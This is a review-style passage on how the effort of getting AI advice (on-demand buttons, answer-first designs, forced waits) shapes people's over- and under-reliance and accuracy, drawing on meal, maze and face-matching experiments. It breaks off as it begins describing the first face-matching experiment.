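# How the effort of getting AI advice affects reliance and accuracy in human decisions

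## Ways of presenting AI advice, and how reliance and effort are measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. Doctors, judges, lenders and recruiters all use such systems. The person decides because models make mistakes that someone who knows the case may catch. But people often accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones, which may be partly due to how they receive the advice. Some systems display it beside every case, while others hold it back until the user clicks, waits or commits to an answer. The access cost of advice is the clicking, typing, waiting, money or attention required to see it. Designers sometimes make advice harder to get on purpose, hoping that people will think about the case before they look at the model's answer. This may work, but it may also just make people look at the advice less often.

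### One decision under five designs

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of online experiments in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport checker does. A face-recognition model compares the same pair and gives a verdict of "match" or "mismatch". The task is convenient for experiments because every answer is clearly right or wrong.

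With always-shown advice, the AI's verdict appears beside the photographs from the start, and the checker can use it or ignore it. Research papers usually call this concurrent advice. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 papers, found that it was the most common arrangement, appearing in 67 of 131 sequences of interaction between user and AI.

On-demand advice stays hidden until the user asks for it. A checker comparing two faces sees only the faces at first and can press a key to see the AI's verdict, but a checker who feels sure can answer without it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) used a button marked "See AI's suggestion" in a task about replacing high-carbohydrate ingredients in pictured meals. They regarded the button as a light form of cognitive forcing, a design that interrupts quick acceptance of advice so that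 the user thinks about the case. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* lists 25 sequences in which users had to request something from the AI, but only three let them answer alone without requesting its solution.

In an answer-first design, the checker answers "match" or "mismatch", then sees the AI's answer and may change their own. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023) describes an answer-first simulation of an airport checkpoint, where participants playing security officers compared an ID photo with a "live" one on the first page and saw the AI's answer on the second. Researchers can compare the first and final answers to judge what the advice changed. However, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that answering first can distort the final answer, because people may anchor on their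 own guess.

Delayed advice appears automatically after a pause. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds, on the theory that people would form a hypothesis while they waited and then test the AI's explanation against it. But people can decide before the advice appears. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical events, participants judged from narrated cases whether a patient needed, for example, a blood transfusion, and the AI's recommendation appeared only when the narration ended. In 31 of the 102 instances with an incorrect recommendation, the participant had already answered and moved on. Counting those 31 as resistance to bad advice would be a mistake because the participants had not seen the recommendation.

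Advice on disagreement is a variant of the answer-first design in which the checker sees the model's verdict only if it contradicts the checker's own answer, as in one of the experiments by Kokje and colleagues. This spares the checker from reading confirmations, but if the checker and the model make the same mistake, no verdict appears and the mistake stands. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, propose a more elaborate filter, in which the system estimates when advice is likely to help.

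### The steps of using advice

Using AI advice can take five steps: noticing a need for help, asking for it, waiting, reading the advice and checking it. For someone comparing two faces, noticing the need means doubting their own impression, and checking might mean looking again at the ears and jawline. Access effort includes noticing, asking and waiting. Checking effort is the effort of judging whether the advice is right after reading it.

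Always-shown advice takes almost no effort to access, but it is no easier to check. A checker who sees "match" still has to work out whether that is true, or accept it without checking. On-demand advice adds only a keypress, so most of the added effort is probably in noticing that advice is needed, since a checker who is confidently wrong has no reason to press the key. Answer-first designs require the checker to solve the case unaided, after which getting the advice takes no further effort.

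Designers can also require extra effort to see something other than the verdict. In a second experiment, Kokje and colleagues always displayed the verdict, but users had to press a key to see a similarity rating for the two faces, which could help them check it. Results from the two arrangements can't simply be combined, because someone who asks for a verdict is probably unsure about the faces, whereas someone who asks for a rating may be unsure about the verdict.

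The effort of checking AI advice depends heavily on what the advice contains. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people verify factual sentences with several versions of an AI assistant. People followed the AI too readily when it showed its explanation, label and confidence, but not when it showed only search results and quoted evidence, which gave them no verdict to accept without reading.

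### Reliance, right and wrong

Reliance is what a person does with the advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting or failing to consult correct advice. For a yes-or-no task such as face matching, the possibilities fit in a small table.

| What the user does | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
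|---|---|---|
| Accepts the advice | Appropriate reliance, correct decision | Over-reliance, wrong decision |
| Rejects the advice | Under-reliance, wrong decision | Appropriate reliance, correct decision |
| Never asks for it | Under-reliance, harmful if the user's own answer is wrong | No reliance, the user's own answer stands |

When a task has more than two possible answers, people can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose badly, so measures of reliance need another category. Participants in the meal experiment chose from lists of about ten ingredients, and Buçinca and colleagues recorded such cases separately as human error.

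The bottom row applies only when users can choose not to see the advice. Kokje and colleagues account for this case by using "AI prediction" for what the model computed and "AI advice" for what the participant saw. An analysis limited to cases where people asked for advice would miss every error caused by not asking.

A harder problem is that the table ignores what the person would have answered without the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and sets out every combination of first answer, advice and final answer. Suppose the checker first thinks "match", the model also returns "match", and both are wrong. Under the usual definition, this counts as over-reliance, although the advice changed nothing. A newer approach looks only at cases where either the first answer or the advice is correct, but not both. It measures relative AI reliance,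 which is switching from a wrong first answer to correct advice, and relative self-reliance, which is keeping a correct first answer despite wrong advice.

Both measures need a first answer, which partly explains why 20 of the 22 studies used a procedure with two or more steps. Always-shown and on-demand advice normally leave no first answer to record, so the most precise measures of reliance don't suit the two designs that differ most clearly in the effort of getting advice. Buçinca and colleagues partly addressed this problem by having other participants answer the same questions without AI, to estimate how many people would have erred without it.

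### Why trust ratings cannot stand in for behaviour

Trust is a user's attitude towards the AI. Researchers usually measure it with a rating. The meal experiment, for instance, asked people how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, with "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement". *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, argues that the link between such ratings and reliance is only probabilistic, and that people may claim to trust a system while acting as if they did not. Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time limits, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, a checker with a long queue may follow a model they distrust.

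Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) also relied heavily on AI despite distrusting it, citing hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They trusted human experts more, but social barriers held them back from consulting them. Interviews cannot establish how common this is, but they show that the same person can have little trust in AI and still rely on it heavily.

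A trust rating also gives one number for a whole system, while appropriate reliance depends on judging each recommendation separately. Someone who gives a system the top rating might follow every recommendation or only the good ones. Raees and Papangelis note that people may also trust a system highly because it agrees with them.

### How accuracy can hide a change in errors

Overall accuracy has a different weakness. Schoeffer and colleagues divide all decisions in a yes-or-no task into four shares: correct adherence (following right advice), wrong adherence (following wrong advice), correct overrides (rejecting wrong advice) and wrong overrides (rejecting right advice). Final accuracy is the sum of the two correct shares:

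$$Acc_{final} = A_{correct} + O_{correct}$$

The AI's own accuracy is $A_{correct} + O_{wrong}$, because its advice was right both when people correctly followed it and when they wrongly overrode it. Substituting gives

$$Acc_{final} = Acc_{AI} + O_{correct} - O_{wrong}$$

A person is more accurate than the AI only if they correct its wrong advice more often than they replace its correct advice with a wrong answer. A design that increases both by the same number does not change accuracy.

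Suppose a model judges 40 pairs of faces and is right on 37 and wrong on 3. Anna, who is always shown the model's advice, follows 35 of the 37 right verdicts and 2 of the 3 wrong ones, so she gets 36 pairs right, or 90%. Ben uses a design that makes him more sceptical. He follows 34 of the right verdicts and only 1 of the wrong ones, and also gets 36 right. Their accuracy is the same even though Ben's over-reliance is half of Anna's (one wrong verdict in three against two in three), because he makes one more error of under-reliance. Kokje and colleagues found a similar pattern, with overall accuracy much the same across designs while the errors shifted.

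The same reliance rate can produce very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. The person's accuracy is 100% if they override only the wrong advice, but 33.3% if they override only right advice.

Anna would also pass some common tests for excessive reliance, even though she followed two of the three wrong verdicts she saw. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several, including whether people accept advice more often than the system is accurate, and whether they accept wrong advice more often than right advice. Anna accepted 37 of 40 verdicts, or 92.5%, which is exactly the model's accuracy. She accepted about 95% of the right verdicts and 67% of the wrong ones, so she passes both tests. Her rate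 of over-reliance also depends on the denominator. It is 67% of the wrong-advice cases, as Buçinca and colleagues define over-reliance, but 5% of all decisions, as Kokje and colleagues break down their results.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how much people rely on AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. It compares the real user with two ideal users. The first makes the best possible use of the AI. The second follows the AI exactly as often as the real user does, but in the best possible cases. The performance gap between the two ideal users is the loss from relying too much or too little overall, and the gap between the second ideal user and the real one is the loss from relying on the AI in the wrong cases. Making advice harder to get changes the amount of reliance if people merely ask less often, but if it makes them think harder,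 their choice of cases should improve as well.

Measuring that choice requires a fair number of cases with wrong advice, and a good model produces few. The face-recognition model in the experiments by Kokje and colleagues was right 92.5% of the time, which left 3 wrong predictions in each block of 40, and they warn that their tests on wrong advice may have lacked statistical power. On-demand designs reduce the number further. A checker who asked for advice on a random quarter of the pairs would see, on average, fewer than one wrong verdict per block. Real users also do not ask at random, so the cases they ask about differ from the rest, which is known as a selection effect.

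Buçinca and colleagues avoided the shortage by simulating an AI that was right 75% of the time. This increases statistical power, but people tend to adjust their reliance to a system's accuracy, even when they aren't told it. Habits formed with a model that is wrong one time in four may therefore not carry over to one that is wrong one time in thirteen.

### Three senses of "cognitive cost"

Researchers use "cognitive cost" to mean at least three things, one of which is time. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites earlier work in which people decided faster and felt more confident when they saw the AI's recommendation first than when they had to answer before seeing it.

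Effort can also be mental, meaning how hard the task feels. Researchers usually measure it with a workload questionnaire such as NASA-TLX, though single questions are also common. In the meal experiment, participants rated the difficulty of the task and the complexity of the system with one question each, and the two ratings did not rise and fall together.

The remaining sense is attention drawn away from the task. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) describes earlier research in which wrong machine labels made people less precise by distracting them from the faces, even when they had been warned that the labels could be wrong.

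Time, effort and attention can vary separately. A user who sits idle through a 30-second wait spends time but makes little effort. A wrong label beside a photograph may draw the user's eye from the evidence without adding time or any sense of strain. When advice is always shown, a quick decision could mean that the advice helped or that the user skipped checking it, and decision time alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

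## Theories of when people ask for advice and when they check it

People who can get advice on demand decide in each case whether to look at it and, if they do, whether to check it. One family of theories treats both decisions as trade-offs. In these theories, people look at or check advice when they expect a better answer to be worth the effort, so they ask less often when advice takes more effort to get. Cognitive forcing is based on another theory, that interrupting people changes how they think about the case. Both theories can explain why people follow less wrong advice when advice is harder to get, but they differ on what happens after someone has asked.

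### When asking pays

Under the trade-off view, it pays to ask when

$$(p_{advice} - p_{alone}) \times V > c$$

Here $p_{alone}$ is the person's chance of being right without the advice, $p_{advice}$ is their chance of being right after seeing it, $V$ is how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, and $c$ is the access cost in the same units as $V$.

In an invented example, Carla compares faces and can ask an AI for advice when she wants it. Of her cases, 70% are easy and 30% are hard. On her own, she gets 95% of the easy cases right but only 60% of the hard ones. The AI is right on 90% of each kind, and Carla takes its answer whenever she asks.

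| When Carla asks | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% | 84.5% |
| On every case | 90% throughout | 90% |
| On hard cases only | 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 90% | 93.5% |
| On a third of the hard cases | 0.7 × 95% + 0.1 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% | 87.5% |

Carla does better by asking only on hard cases than she or the AI would do alone, because each then decides the cases it is better at. But if she asks on only a third of the hard cases, she does worse than someone who is always shown the advice and follows it without thinking. To match that person's 90% accuracy, she must ask on about 61% of the hard cases.

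Suppose each right answer earns Carla $1. On a hard case, asking raises her chance of being right by 30 percentage points, which is worth 30 cents, so she should ask only when the access cost is below that. On an easy case, taking the AI's answer lowers her chance by 5 points, so she shouldn't ask even if asking is free. Real cases vary more in difficulty, so requests would fall gradually as the access cost rose, starting with the cases where advice was worth least.

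All of this assumes that Carla knows which cases are hard. If she can't tell, every case looks like an average one, where she is right 84.5% of the time and the AI 90%. A request is worth only 5.5 cents on average, so she should always ask if asking costs less than that and never ask if it costs more. An access cost of 10 cents would therefore stop her from asking at all, even when a request is worth 30 cents.

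Most people are probably somewhere in between. Suppose Carla feels unsure on two-thirds of the hard cases and a tenth of the easy ones, and asks whenever she feels unsure. Her accuracy is just over 90%, hardly better than if she followed the AI every time. A request is worth about 21 cents to her on average, because roughly a quarter of her requests are about easy cases that she would have handled better alone. She loses more on the hard cases where she feels sure, and making advice easier to get would not help with those.

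### Why a few seconds can matter

*Soft constraints in interactive behavior* (Gray and Fu, 2004) found that a tiny effort to access information can have more than a tiny effect, contrary to what the rule suggests. Gray and Fu had people program a simulated video recorder, with the details of the programme available on the screen. In some conditions the details were in plain view, and in others people had to uncover them first. Gray and Fu also varied how hard the details were to remember.

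Gray and Fu distinguish hard constraints, which determine what a person can do with an interface, from soft constraints, which determine what they are most likely to do. They argue that when people choose without deliberating, they take the route that requires the least effort, and that time spent recalling something counts the same as time spent looking or moving the hand. Consistent with this, people in their results relied on memory even when looking at the screen would have taken only slightly more effort, and even though relying on memory led to more errors.

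If the same holds for AI advice, having to click a button could discourage requests far more than the rule predicts. A person acting on soft constraints compares the effort of clicking with the effort of guessing, and may hardly consider accuracy. However, the information on Gray and Fu's screen was always correct, and the task was routine. Someone deciding whether to consult an AI about a serious case might deliberate more, and would also have to consider that the AI could be wrong.

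Kirlik (1993) argued in *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction* that the burden of setting up and managing an automated aid can outweigh its benefits, so a well-adapted user would ignore it. The argument grew out of a puzzling experiment that Kirlik (1991) describes in detail in *Acquisition and Production of Skilled Behavior in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks*. Participants flew a simulated scout helicopter on 30-minute missions while typing commands to four other helicopters. They could steer the scout manually or use an autopilot, which flew at up to 75% of the top manual speed and used more fuel. The experimenters expected people flying alone to switch on the autopilot whenever they had to type and to steer manually the rest of the time.

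None of the five solo participants did so. Two used the autopilot nearly all the time and one hardly ever used it. The other two switched back and forth, but were no more likely to use it while typing than at other times. The set-up time was probably the reason. Switching on the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while typing a command took 5 to 15 seconds, and some commands were too urgent to delay.

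Kirlik built a mathematical model to find the best strategy under different conditions. The autopilot earns 1 point per second and manual steering earns $M$ points. Someone who types without the autopilot earns nothing, because the helicopter coasts to a stop. Typing takes 10 seconds on average, with 40 seconds between commands, so always steering by hand earns $0.8M$ per second. A simplified version of the model gives the average earnings from switching to the autopilot for each command:

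$$\frac{40M + 10 - Ps}{51 + s}$$

Here $s$ is the set-up time in seconds, $P$ is the penalty for each second that a command is late, and the extra second in the denominator is for switching the autopilot off. Suppose manual steering is 40% better than the autopilot ($M = 1.4$) and delays carry no penalty. Always steering by hand earns 1.12 points per second. Switching earns 1.27 with a one-second set-up, but just under 1.12 with an eight-second one. The full model gives nearly the same result, with switching worthwhile only if the set-up takes seven seconds or less. When the penalty for delay is high ($P = 5$), switching is worthwhile only if the set-up takes a second or less.

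So the participants may have been right to ignore the designers' plan. Kirlik could not measure the penalty for delay precisely, and the model identifies good strategies without explaining how people arrive at them. Still, it shows why the effort of getting help has to be judged against the size of the job. Eight seconds is a long time to spend getting ten seconds of help, but would be trivial before an hour's work. A low request rate doesn't by itself reveal a mistake, since Gray and Fu's participants lost accuracy by avoiding a small effort, while Kirlik's may have lost nothing.

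### Judging one's own need for help

Asking an AI is also a form of cognitive offloading, which *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. The paper's everyday examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. People offload more when a task would otherwise take more mental work, but their decisions also depend on how good they think they are at that work. These self-evaluations can be wrong and may lead people to offload at the wrong times, according to the paper's highlights, which Neuroscience News included in *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*.

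Memory experiments support the link between confidence and the use of outside help. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, participants could save some items externally and consult them later. They tended to save the most difficult ones, which improved their performance, and their confidence in their memory predicted whether they used what they had saved. Carla needs to do roughly the same, but she has to judge the AI as well as herself, because its advice may be wrong, whereas a saved item is an exact copy of something the person has already seen.

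Both judgements can be wrong. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *The efficiency-gain illusion* that people expect AI to save much more time on simple tasks than it does, which would encourage requests that aren't worth making. Using AI may also distort the confidence that later requests depend on. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* reports that people who handed over judgement to an AI became overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident. An overconfident user would ask too rarely, so the effort of getting advice could affect people differently as they get used to a system.

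### The cost of checking

Once Carla has seen the AI's answer, she can accept it or check it. Suppose $q$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $d$ is the chance that checking would lead her to correct a wrong answer, and $k$ is the checking cost. If she never mistakenly rejects right advice, checking pays when

$$q \times d \times V > k$$

If the advice is wrong 10% of the time, a perfect check is worth 10 cents to her. If she would give up more than 10 cents to avoid the effort of checking, she does better to accept the answer, even though it will occasionally be wrong. The effort of getting the advice doesn't affect this decision because she has already made that effort.

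Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, developed a similar theory to explain why explanations, which researchers had hoped would help people spot an AI's mistakes, did not reduce over-reliance in most experiments. They argue that over-reliance is a strategic choice, though people may not make it consciously. Many researchers had concluded that people are naturally prone to accept what a machine tells them. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that checking the explanation in those experiments was about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal gains little from a list of estimates for each ingredient, since each of those needs checking too.

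The researchers tested this with mazes, which let them vary the effort of solving a problem separately from the effort of checking an answer. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one, and a simulated AI, correct 80% of the time, suggested an exit. People working alone had scored 83.5% in pilot tests, so following the AI blindly offered no obvious advantage. Five studies with 731 online participants varied the size of the maze, the form of the explanation and the pay.

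In the study of task difficulty, some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Without the highlighting, over-reliance was higher in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). The theory predicts this because medium mazes took more work to solve, while accepting the AI's answer took none. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but in hard ones (50 by 50) it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues had correctly predicted that explanations would help in harder mazes, but they had expected the benefit to begin with medium ones.

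Another study kept the mazes the same and made the explanation harder to use. Instead of a highlighted path, some participants got written directions such as "left, left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze. In both medium and hard mazes, over-reliance was higher with the written directions than with the highlighted path, and no lower than with no explanation. The two explanations described the same route, so the difference must have come from the effort of following it.

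Making the AI's mistakes more obvious reduced over-reliance. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the participants who saw this followed the AI when it was wrong. The group had only 15 people and the study was exploratory, so this doesn't show that the true rate is zero. But the result fits the theory well, because over-reliance disappeared when checking became almost effortless, without any obstacle or delay.

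Vasconcelos and colleagues then paid participants solving hard mazes a bonus of 1 cent for each right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Participants followed wrong advice less often when the bonus was larger, with or without highlighted paths. This is hard to explain if over-reliance is a fixed habit.

The last study measured how much participants valued an explanation by how much reward they would give up to get it. They chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation as well for a smaller, changing reward. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlighted paths in medium mazes than in easy ones, and in medium mazes about 19 more for highlighted paths than for written directions. Participants therefore gave up the most credits for explanations in roughly the conditions where explanations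 saved the most work.

The mazes were unusually favourable to checking because every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules, so anyone who looked carefully could find the error. Many real explanations only point to parts of an image or phrases in a text that influenced the model, and someone can study them closely without learning whether the answer is right. In the checking rule, $d$ would then be small, and checking might not be worth even a little effort. The stakes were also low and some participants found the mazes fun, which may have made them more willing to check than a tired professional would be.

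### When free advice increases effort

In *Human and Machine* (2024), Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt show that effortless access to advice does not necessarily make people think less, even if they dislike mental effort. Their model uses rational inattention, an economic theory in which people decide how closely to examine a case by weighing the benefit of knowing more against the mental effort of finding out. The machine in the model gives people accurate but possibly incomplete information, which takes no effort to read.

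A simplified example shows how free information can prompt more work. Suppose 95% of photo pairs match, a right answer is worth $1, and examining a pair always reveals the truth but takes effort that the checker values at 10 cents. A checker who answers "match" without looking is right 95% of the time. Looking would gain only 5 cents on average, so the checker doesn't look. Now suppose a machine flags 10% of the pairs as doubtful, and 40% of the flagged pairs are mismatches. Looking at a flagged pair gains 40 cents on average, so the checker examines all the flagged pairs and still answers "match" for the rest without looking. The checker now examines one pair in ten instead of none, and accuracy rises from 95% to 99%.

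The machine increased effort by making the checker less certain. If the checker had been unsure about every pair and examining them all, the same machine could have reduced effort by settling some of the cases. Boyacı and colleagues find that machine input always improves overall accuracy in their model, though it can make certain errors, such as false positives, more common. They also find that machine input can increase effort when people are under the most mental strain, for example from time pressure or multitasking. In the example, this corresponds to a checker who had stopped examining pairs because it took too much effort.

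The model leaves out wrong advice, so it can't show how over-reliance would change. But it undermines the idea that people think hard only when advice is difficult to get, because always-shown advice could prompt more thought than on-demand advice if it raises doubts about cases the user would never have asked about.

### The argument that obstacles make people think

The case for adding obstacles comes from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking that uses rules of thumb (System 1) from slow, analytical thinking that takes effort (System 2). Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely use System 2 to assess individual pieces of AI advice, and instead follow the AI based on a general impression of its competence. Explanations may make this worse, because people can take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without reading it.

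If so, better explanations won't help until something makes people read them. Buçinca and colleagues looked to medicine, where many diagnostic errors come from faulty reasoning about facts the doctor already has. Hospitals have tried checklists, diagnostic time-outs and asking doctors to rule out an alternative, all of which interrupt doctors while they are deciding. Some evidence suggests that these interruptions improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand.

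Buçinca and colleagues expected people to engage with an on-demand explanation because they had asked for it. They also cite evidence that people can resist unsolicited advice when it contradicts their first idea. If people are more open to advice they have requested, providing it only on request might reduce under-reliance as well, at least on the cases where they ask.

But it's unclear why pressing a button should trigger analysis. The person may press it because they have already thought about the case and got stuck, or because they want an answer without thinking. Unlike a 30-second wait, a click takes only a moment, and someone who clicks on every case may soon do it automatically, which would make the click itself a System 1 response.

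Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest instead that cognitive forcing works by increasing the effort needed to rely on the AI. This explanation is incomplete for on-demand advice. In the meal experiment, the suggestion and its explanation were behind the same button, so clicking took the same effort whether a person meant to check the advice or simply accept it. Increasing that effort makes both options less attractive compared with answering alone, but it gives someone who has already clicked no new reason to check the advice.

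### Where the two accounts disagree

Dual-process theorists agree that analytical thinking (System 2) takes effort, and a larger bonus might work by making people willing to do it. The theories disagree about what an obstacle does.

| Outcome when designers add an obstacle | If it acts as a price | If it triggers analytical thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate | Falls as the obstacle grows | Need not fall |
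| Over-reliance across all cases | Falls because people see less wrong advice | Falls because people catch more wrong advice |
| Over-reliance where people asked | Unchanged for the same person and case | Falls |
| Under-reliance | Rises if people miss advice they needed | Need not rise |

Over-reliance measured across all cases can't distinguish between people checking advice more and requesting it less often. For example, Carla judges 100 pairs, and the AI is wrong on 10 of them, seven easy and three hard. If the advice is always shown and she never checks it, she follows all 10 wrong answers. If she has to press a button to see advice and does so only on hard pairs, she sees three wrong answers and follows all three. Her over-reliance falls from 100% of the AI's errors to 30%, although she checks no more than before. If the button had made her think analytically, she would have rejected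 some of those three.

Comparing only the cases where people asked can also mislead, because of the selection effect. Suppose another checker, Dan, sees all the advice and catches five of the seven wrong answers on easy pairs but none of the three on hard pairs. His over-reliance is 50%. With a button to request advice, he asks only about the hard pairs, thinks a little harder and catches one of the three wrong answers. His over-reliance on requested advice is 67%, which looks worse even though he has improved on those pairs. A fair comparison would use the same hard pairs with always-shown advice, where his over-reliance was 100%.

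Experimenters could avoid the problem by adding the obstacle after the request. Everyone would ask for advice in the same way, but a random half of the requests would require a few extra clicks before the answer appeared. These clicks would come too late to affect which cases people ask about. If few people gave up partway and those who finished over-relied less, that would suggest the obstacle had changed how they think. A forced wait would be a less decisive test because people with nothing else to do can think about the case without losing any time, so both theories predict that some of them will.

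## Experiments comparing advice on request with advice always shown

Randomised experiments help to show whether having to ask for AI advice makes people check it more carefully or just see less of it. Experimenters randomly assign people either to see the advice beside every case or to have to ask for it, so a difference in errors should come from the design and not from the sort of person who prefers it. Researchers have made this comparison, or something close to it, with photographed meals, pairs of faces and questions about films. They found no clear gain in overall accuracy from making people ask. The errors changed in some experiments, and the size of the change depended largely on how often people asked.

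### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues ran their meal experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and the top performer in each batch received a $3 bonus. The analysis covers 199 of the 260 participants. The researchers excluded 49 who kept picking ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who had used only exploratory designs that the paper doesn't report.

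Participants first chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a replacement that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A random guess would find the main carbohydrate source about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time. The simulated AI was right on 75% of the meals. On the rest, it got the first choice wrong and suggested replacing the ingredient with the second-most carbohydrates, which was already low in carbohydrates. Someone who looked carefully at the plate could catch this without knowing how the AI worked.

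Two designs always showed the AI's suggestion with an explanation, which gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for the top four replacements. One of these also displayed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain. There were three forcing designs. Participants had to press a button to see the suggestion in one, answer before seeing it in another, and wait 30 seconds for it in the third. Another version had no AI. Each participant used two randomly chosen designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. Three of the 12 came with a wrong suggestion.

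| | No AI | Advice always shown | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of source | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who always saw it found the main source in only 8% of meals, compared with 49% for people with no AI. The forcing designs raised this to 27%, recovering a little less than half of the lost accuracy. Over-reliance fell from 64% to 48%, while participants' own mistakes, which made up the rest of the wrong answers, were about as common either way. On the complete replacement (both choices together), over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could easily be due to chance.

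Overall accuracy hardly changed even though people caught many more of the AI's errors, so they must have done worse on the meals where the AI was right. The averages imply that people found the main source in roughly 72% of those meals when the advice was always shown, and 67% with the forcing designs. These figures are approximate because the averages are statistical estimates rather than plain counts, but they suggest that under-reliance rose as over-reliance fell. Both changes would follow if people simply used the AI less.

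All these figures pool the three forcing designs, so they don't isolate the effect of having to ask. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three, but they don't report separate results for the button or how often people requested advice. On average, fewer than 50 people used each design, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference. If the groups were the same size, a 16-point average fall in over-reliance could mean 16 points in each design, or 24 points in two of them and nothing in the third.

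Pooling the conditions also makes it unclear how over-reliance fell, because people who answer before seeing the advice can avoid over-reliance only by rejecting wrong suggestions, while people who can request advice with a button can also avoid it by not asking.

The participants' ratings show little sign of extra thinking. On a five-point scale, they rated their agreement with "I found this task difficult" at 2.86 when the advice was always shown, 2.84 with the forcing designs, and 3.66 without any AI. They rated the forcing designs as more complex than the design that always showed the advice (2.95 compared with 2.64). The forcing designs therefore seem to have made the system more of a nuisance without making the task feel harder. People may still have thought harder without noticing it or calling it difficulty, and a single question is a crude measure.

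Some evidence points the other way. Participants who rated the task as more demanding were better at finding the carbohydrate source when the AI was wrong, and worse when it was right. Those who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. But these are correlations, and someone who distrusts an AI may both work harder and reject more of its suggestions, whatever the design.

### Need for Cognition

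Need for Cognition is a personality trait that describes how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. High scorers tend to look for more information and process it more deeply, while low scorers are more likely to judge information by surface cues such as the fame of its source. Buçinca and colleagues measured the trait with four questions and split their participants into a high and a low half. They worried that the forcing designs would mostly help people who were already doing well. The high scorers did do better, getting both choices right on 44% of meals compared with 23% for the low scorers.

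| When the AI was wrong | High scorers: always shown | High scorers: forcing | Low scorers: always shown | Low scorers: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong source | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Found the main source | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Got both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

The researchers concluded that the forcing designs helped high scorers more. Over-reliance fell significantly only among high scorers, and only they became significantly better at getting both choices right when the AI was wrong. Both halves improved significantly at finding the main source, by 21 and 17 percentage points. But the researchers tested each half separately, and a significant result in one half and a non-significant result in the other doesn't establish that the effects differ. The evidence for unequal benefits is therefore weaker than their conclusion suggests.

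When advice was always shown, high scorers surprisingly over-relied more than low scorers, partly because low scorers made more mistakes of their own. Low scorers chose an ingredient that was neither the AI's suggestion nor the right answer on 38% of the meals the AI got wrong, compared with 16% for high scorers. High scorers therefore had more over-reliance to reduce.

With the obstacles, high scorers' trust in the AI also fell from 3.89 to 3.56, and their wish to use the system often fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Neither changed significantly among low scorers. Difficulty ratings rose slightly for high scorers (from 2.50 to 2.70) and fell for low scorers (from 3.27 to 2.96). Neither change was significant, but people who like thinking could have made some extra effort even though the average rating stayed flat.

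*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that people low in Need for Cognition were unlikely to request AI help when it was available on demand. For these people, on-demand advice may be close to having no AI at all. That would protect them from wrong suggestions, but it could reduce their accuracy overall. In the meal experiment, people without AI found the main source in 42% of meals, compared with 56% for people who always saw the advice.

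### Asking for a verdict on two faces

Kokje and colleagues isolated the effect of having to ask for advice. In their first face-matching experiment, the same 80 people judged 80 pairs of faces with the AI's verdict always visible and another 80 with the verdict shown only if they pressed a key. The experiment had two versions with the sets of pairs swapped, so that each pair appeared under both designs. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not how often, and they weren't told whether their own answers were right. The best 10% earned a bonus.

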